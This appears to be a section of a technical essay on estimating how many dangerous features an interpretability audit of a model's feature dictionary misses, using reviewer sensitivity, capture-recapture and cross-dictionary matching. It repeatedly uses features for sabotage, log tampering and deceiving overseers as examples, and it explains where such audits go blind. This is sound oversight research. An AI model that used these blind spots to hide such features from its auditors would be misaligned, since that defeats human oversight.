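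An auditor can measure how often reviewers miss dangerous features by hiding known ones in their queue. If new reviewers recognise 32 of the 40 confirmed features, their estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a lower bound of about 67%. At 67% sensitivity, 3,000 reviews provide about as much evidence as 2,000 reviews that miss nothing. Even 67% is probably too high, because earlier reviewers had already recognised these 40 features as dangerous.

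### Model reviewers checked by people

A language model can read the passages for all 9,995,000 features, which removes the need to sample. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless feature in a thousand. People then have about 10,000 flagged features to check, which takes 133 hours. If they confirm that none is dangerous, the limit on the number missed depends on the model's sensitivity:

| Share of dangerous features the model recognises | Limit on missed features at 95% confidence |
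|---|---|
| 80% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 30% | 8 |
| 5% | 58 |

A model that detects only one dangerous feature in twenty would still give a far better limit than 3,000 perfect human reviews. Using a model as the reviewer is the only approach here that makes a useful limit affordable on an ordinary budget, so an audit in late 2026 would have good reason to try it.

The auditor has to know the reviewing model's sensitivity, but can measure it only on dangerous features that are already known or planted, and then has to assume that the model does as well on the features that the search missed. This assumption may not hold, because a model also wrote the labels after reading similar passages. If that model mistook log tampering for server maintenance, a similar model may make the same mistake during review. The table also assumes that the reviewing model's errors are independent. If the model misreads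 every feature in which sabotage looks like routine work, it could miss thirty dangerous features for the same reason that it misses one.

People can thoroughly check the flagged features but only a small fraction of the rejected ones. If they found no dangerous features in a sample of 3,000 rejected ones, there could again be up to about 10,000 that the search missed. The DECODE classifiers had poor accuracy, but they used only 11 summary statistics per feature. A current language model may do much better because it can read the passages.

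The model could instead give each feature a probability of being dangerous, and the auditor could add up the probabilities of the rejected features to estimate how many dangerous ones the search missed. Yang and colleagues use this method for documents. The probabilities must be *calibrated*, meaning that about 1% of the features given a probability of 1% are dangerous. An average probability of one in 10,000 would imply about 1,000 missed features, and an average of one in a million about 10. A human check of 3,000 features would probably find no dangerous ones in either case.

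## Comparing the results of separate searches

An auditor can run a second search and compare its results with those of the first, instead of reviewing millions of passed-over features. There may be few dangerous features left to find if two very different searches find mostly the same ones, but there are probably many more if the results mostly differ. *Capture-recapture*, a method that ecologists use to count wild animals, estimates the total from the overlap.

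### Estimating a total from the overlap

In another invented audit, search A finds 30 dangerous features, search B finds 24, and 18 features appear in both sets of results. Search B therefore found 18 of A's 30, or 60%. If those 30 are typical of all the dangerous features, B found 60% of the total, which makes the total 24/0.6, or 40. In general,

estimated total = found by A × found by B / found by both

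Together the searches found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different features, so they missed about 4. The formula is the one used for planted features, with A's results in place of the plants.

Even if every assumption holds, 4 is only the best estimate of how many the searches missed. At 95% confidence, the dictionary could contain as many as 48 dangerous features, which would mean the searches missed 12.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies the method to two sets of records and lists four conditions. The sources must be independent, items that appear in both must be matched correctly, every item must be equally likely to appear, and the population must not change. Within one dictionary, correct matching and an unchanging population are easy to ensure, because every feature has a number and the dictionary stays the same between searches, but independence and equal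 likelihood are much harder.

### Features that both searches miss

Suppose the dictionary contains 40 more dangerous features that neither search can find, because their labels describe routine server maintenance. The counts would still be 30, 24 and 18, and the estimate would still be 40. But the true total would be 80, and the searches would have found 45% of the dangerous features, not 90%. The auditor can't tell from the counts which case is true.

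The estimate can also be badly wrong when every feature can be found. Suppose there are 30 easy features, which each search finds 80% of the time, and 60 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each search then finds about 30 features, and about 20 of those are found by both. The estimate is about 45, half the true total of 90, although neither search influenced the other.

Epidemiologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many cases their records miss. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the estimate is too low if appearing in one source makes a case more likely to appear in the other, and too high if it makes this less likely. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites earlier work that found no direct way to test whether the sources are independent or whether all cases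 are equally likely to be recorded.

Comparing two searches of the same labels will almost certainly underestimate the number of dangerous features. Neither a keyword search nor a language model acting as judge would flag the label "commands for clearing log files on Linux servers" as related to deception. At best, the formula estimates how many dangerous features have adequate labels.

Using several different models as judges may not help much. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten language models could rediscover known software vulnerabilities. With context about the code, all ten models found the same 21 vulnerabilities and missed the same 11. Nine of those 11 were in programs written in C, so the models' failures had a common cause. An auditor could make two label searches less alike by having another model write a second set of labels from different passages, but both models might still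 misread the same features.

### Three or more searches

A third search can reveal some kinds of dependence between the other two. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* compared three sources of breast cancer cases. One pair gave an estimate of 958 cases, while the other two pairs gave 814 and 766. The researchers used the third source to confirm that the first pair were not independent, then merged that pair and got an estimate of about 803. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* also merged two closely linked official records before comparing them with church records. Similarly, an auditor should merge all searches of the same labels, then compare the result with a search that doesn't use labels.

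With several searches, the auditor can also use *Chao's estimator*, which needs only three counts:

estimated total = n + f₁²/(2f₂)

Here n is the number of different features found, f₁ is the number found by exactly one search, and f₂ is the number found by exactly two. The formula comes from assuming that many independent searches together find each feature λ times on average. The expected share of features found once is then λe^(−λ), and the share found twice is λ²e^(−λ)/2. Dividing the square of the first by twice the second gives e^(−λ), which is the share that no search finds.

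For example, suppose five searches find 60 different features, 20 of them in only one search and 10 in exactly two. The formula gives 60 + 400/20, or 80. For a small number of searches t, the usual correction multiplies the second term by (t − 1)/t, which lowers the estimate to 76, or about 16 missed features.

If some features are harder to find than others, the true total tends to be higher than this estimate. *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023) therefore describes Chao's estimator as a lower bound, and *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) warns that it can severely underestimate the size of a very mixed population. A lower bound can show that a search missed many features, but an auditor who wants to claim that few remain needs an upper bound.

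The total size of a population can't be estimated reliably when some individuals are more likely to be captured than others. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) therefore estimates only how many individuals have a chance of capture above some threshold. An auditor could use this method to estimate how many dangerous features a search has, say, at least a 10% chance of finding. This would be more reliable than an estimate of the total, but it would exclude the features with the most misleading labels.

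### Searches based on activity

The most useful second search doesn't depend on labels. An auditor can run harmful and harmless texts through the model and pick out the features whose activity differs most between them. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) did this with 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, to find features relevant to refusals. It kept every feature whose average activity differed by more than 0.1, which left 25 that were more active on harmful prompts and 50 that were more active on harmless ones. At 0.8 minutes each, a reviewer could examine all 75 in an hour.

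*SAFER* ranked all 16,384 features in its dictionary by comparing their activity on preferred and rejected answers:

score = (h⁺ − h⁻)/(h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

Here h⁺ is a feature's total activity on preferred answers, h⁻ is its total on rejected ones, and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. C prevents features with very little activity from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.02, although both are three times as active on preferred answers. This reduces noise, but it would also push a rare dangerous feature far down the ranking.

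The method found relevant features. When GPT-4o rated the 100 top-ranked features and 100 random ones for relevance to safety, the ratings for the top-ranked features were concentrated near the maximum of 5, while those for the random ones were spread more evenly. That spread suggests that some relevant features ranked lower, so this search also misses some. The researchers kept 32 features for their experiments and didn't run a label search for comparison.

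In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) avoided labels because of the limits of automatic labelling. To find features related to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, they used 2,020 pairs of prompts. Each pair contained a harmful request alone and the same request inside a jailbreak. They compared feature activity on the words of the request, then used a statistical test to select features whose activity consistently rose or fell when the jailbreak was added.

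Changing the activity of these features made four models safer. On Llama 3.1 8B, the safety score rose from 67.5 to 74.1, and none of the three measures of usefulness fell by more than 10 points. A similar method applied directly to the model's activity, without a dictionary, did not improve safety under the same limit.

But few of the labels would have led an auditor to these features. The top feature for Llama 3.1 8B was about freedom of speech and assembly, and Assogba and colleagues could see no pattern in the second. The third was labelled as about music artists, but many of its passages also mentioned dangerous behaviour, harm or other sensitive subjects. Other labels in the top 25 were about healthy drinks and Java code.

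### What these cases suggest about label recall

A label search for jailbreaks or harmful requests would probably have missed the first three of those features. This suggests that label searches can have low recall for features that affect how a model handles harmful requests. The music feature is the clearest example, because its passages contained a warning that its label left out.

But these examples don't provide a rate. Assogba and colleagues selected features for a consistent change in activity, and nobody judged which of them were dangerous. All the top 25 became less active when the request was inside a jailbreak, so some may help the model recognise harm, and others may respond to something incidental in the prompts. The researchers also changed many features at once, so the improvement in safety doesn't show that the free-speech feature contributed.

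An auditor could estimate a label search's recall by having reviewers examine every feature an activity search returns, with the labels hidden, and then calculating the share of the dangerous ones that the label search also returned. If search A in the invented audit used labels and search B used activity, the label search found 18 of the 24 dangerous features that B found. That is a recall of 75%, with a lower bound of about 57% at 95% confidence.

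This figure applies to the kind of dangerous features that an activity search finds. Features that respond strongly to obviously harmful texts probably have better labels than average, so the label search may miss a larger share of the other dangerous features. Both searches could also miss features for log tampering if none of the harmful texts described it.

Hiding the labels is important because a search that starts from activity can still depend on them. Templeton and colleagues found that their targeted prompts were much more effective with automatic labels, which showed at a glance what each feature represented. An auditor who skims the results by their labels may miss the music feature for the same reason a label search would.

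### Comparing different dictionaries

The auditor could also train a second dictionary on the same model and search its labels. This might find concepts that the first dictionary lacks. But to use capture-recapture, the auditor would have to decide which features in the two dictionaries are the same.

Researchers usually match features by direction. The autoencoder uses one direction to detect each feature and another to rebuild the model's activity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize their average similarity. They did this separately for each kind of direction and counted a feature as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

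The dictionaries differed only in their random starting values, but for Llama 3 8B they shared 30% of their 131,000 features. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42%. Even with nine dictionaries for that model, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched features had good labels, so a single dictionary probably lacks many meaningful features.

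Such disagreement makes the capture-recapture estimate almost meaningless. Suppose two dictionaries each contain 100 dangerous features and share 30 of them, for a total of 170 distinct features. If each search finds 80% of the features in its dictionary, each finds 80, about 19 of which the other also finds, and the estimate is 333. If each finds only 50%, the estimate is still 333, because recall cancels out of the formula. The auditor can therefore use the estimate to judge how much the dictionaries agree, but not how well the searches work.

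The matching rule can change the result just as much. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on 50 million and 500 million tokens. For one design, both kinds of direction gave the same counterpart for 83% of features, but only 29% also reached the 0.7 similarity threshold. A looser rule would include some bad matches, such as a pair with moderate similarity in which one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

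Missed matches make the estimate too high. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities* describes this problem for children who are counted twice but not recognised as the same child. In the invented audit, if a strict rule matched only 9 of the 18 shared features, the estimate would double to 80. If a loose rule matched each of B's 24 features to one of A's, the estimate would fall to 30, and the auditor would conclude that A had missed nothing.

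Features also differ greatly in how often they reappear across dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting values. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but most reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and had much less effect on the model's predictions. Dangerous features that are rarely active may therefore be less likely than average to reappear.

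The unstable features rarely matched individually, but together they covered much the same range of directions in each dictionary. So two dictionaries may contain the same information but divide it differently, as also happens when a feature splits. The auditor could have reviewers match the results by the danger they describe instead of by direction. The estimate would then count dangerous concepts, but it would depend on whether the reviewers treated "deceiving an overseer" and "doctoring logs" as one concept or two.

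Recent findings on agreement are more encouraging. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that larger dictionaries recover more of a fixed set of features, starting with the most common. They tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers for comparison. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a change to training that significantly improves agreement between dictionaries with different starting values.

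Better agreement would make features easier to match, but it would not make the searches independent. If all dictionaries learn the common concepts first, they will tend to lack the same rare ones. Two searches could then find exactly the same dangerous concepts, giving an estimate of zero missed, even though both dictionaries lacked a feature for log tampering.
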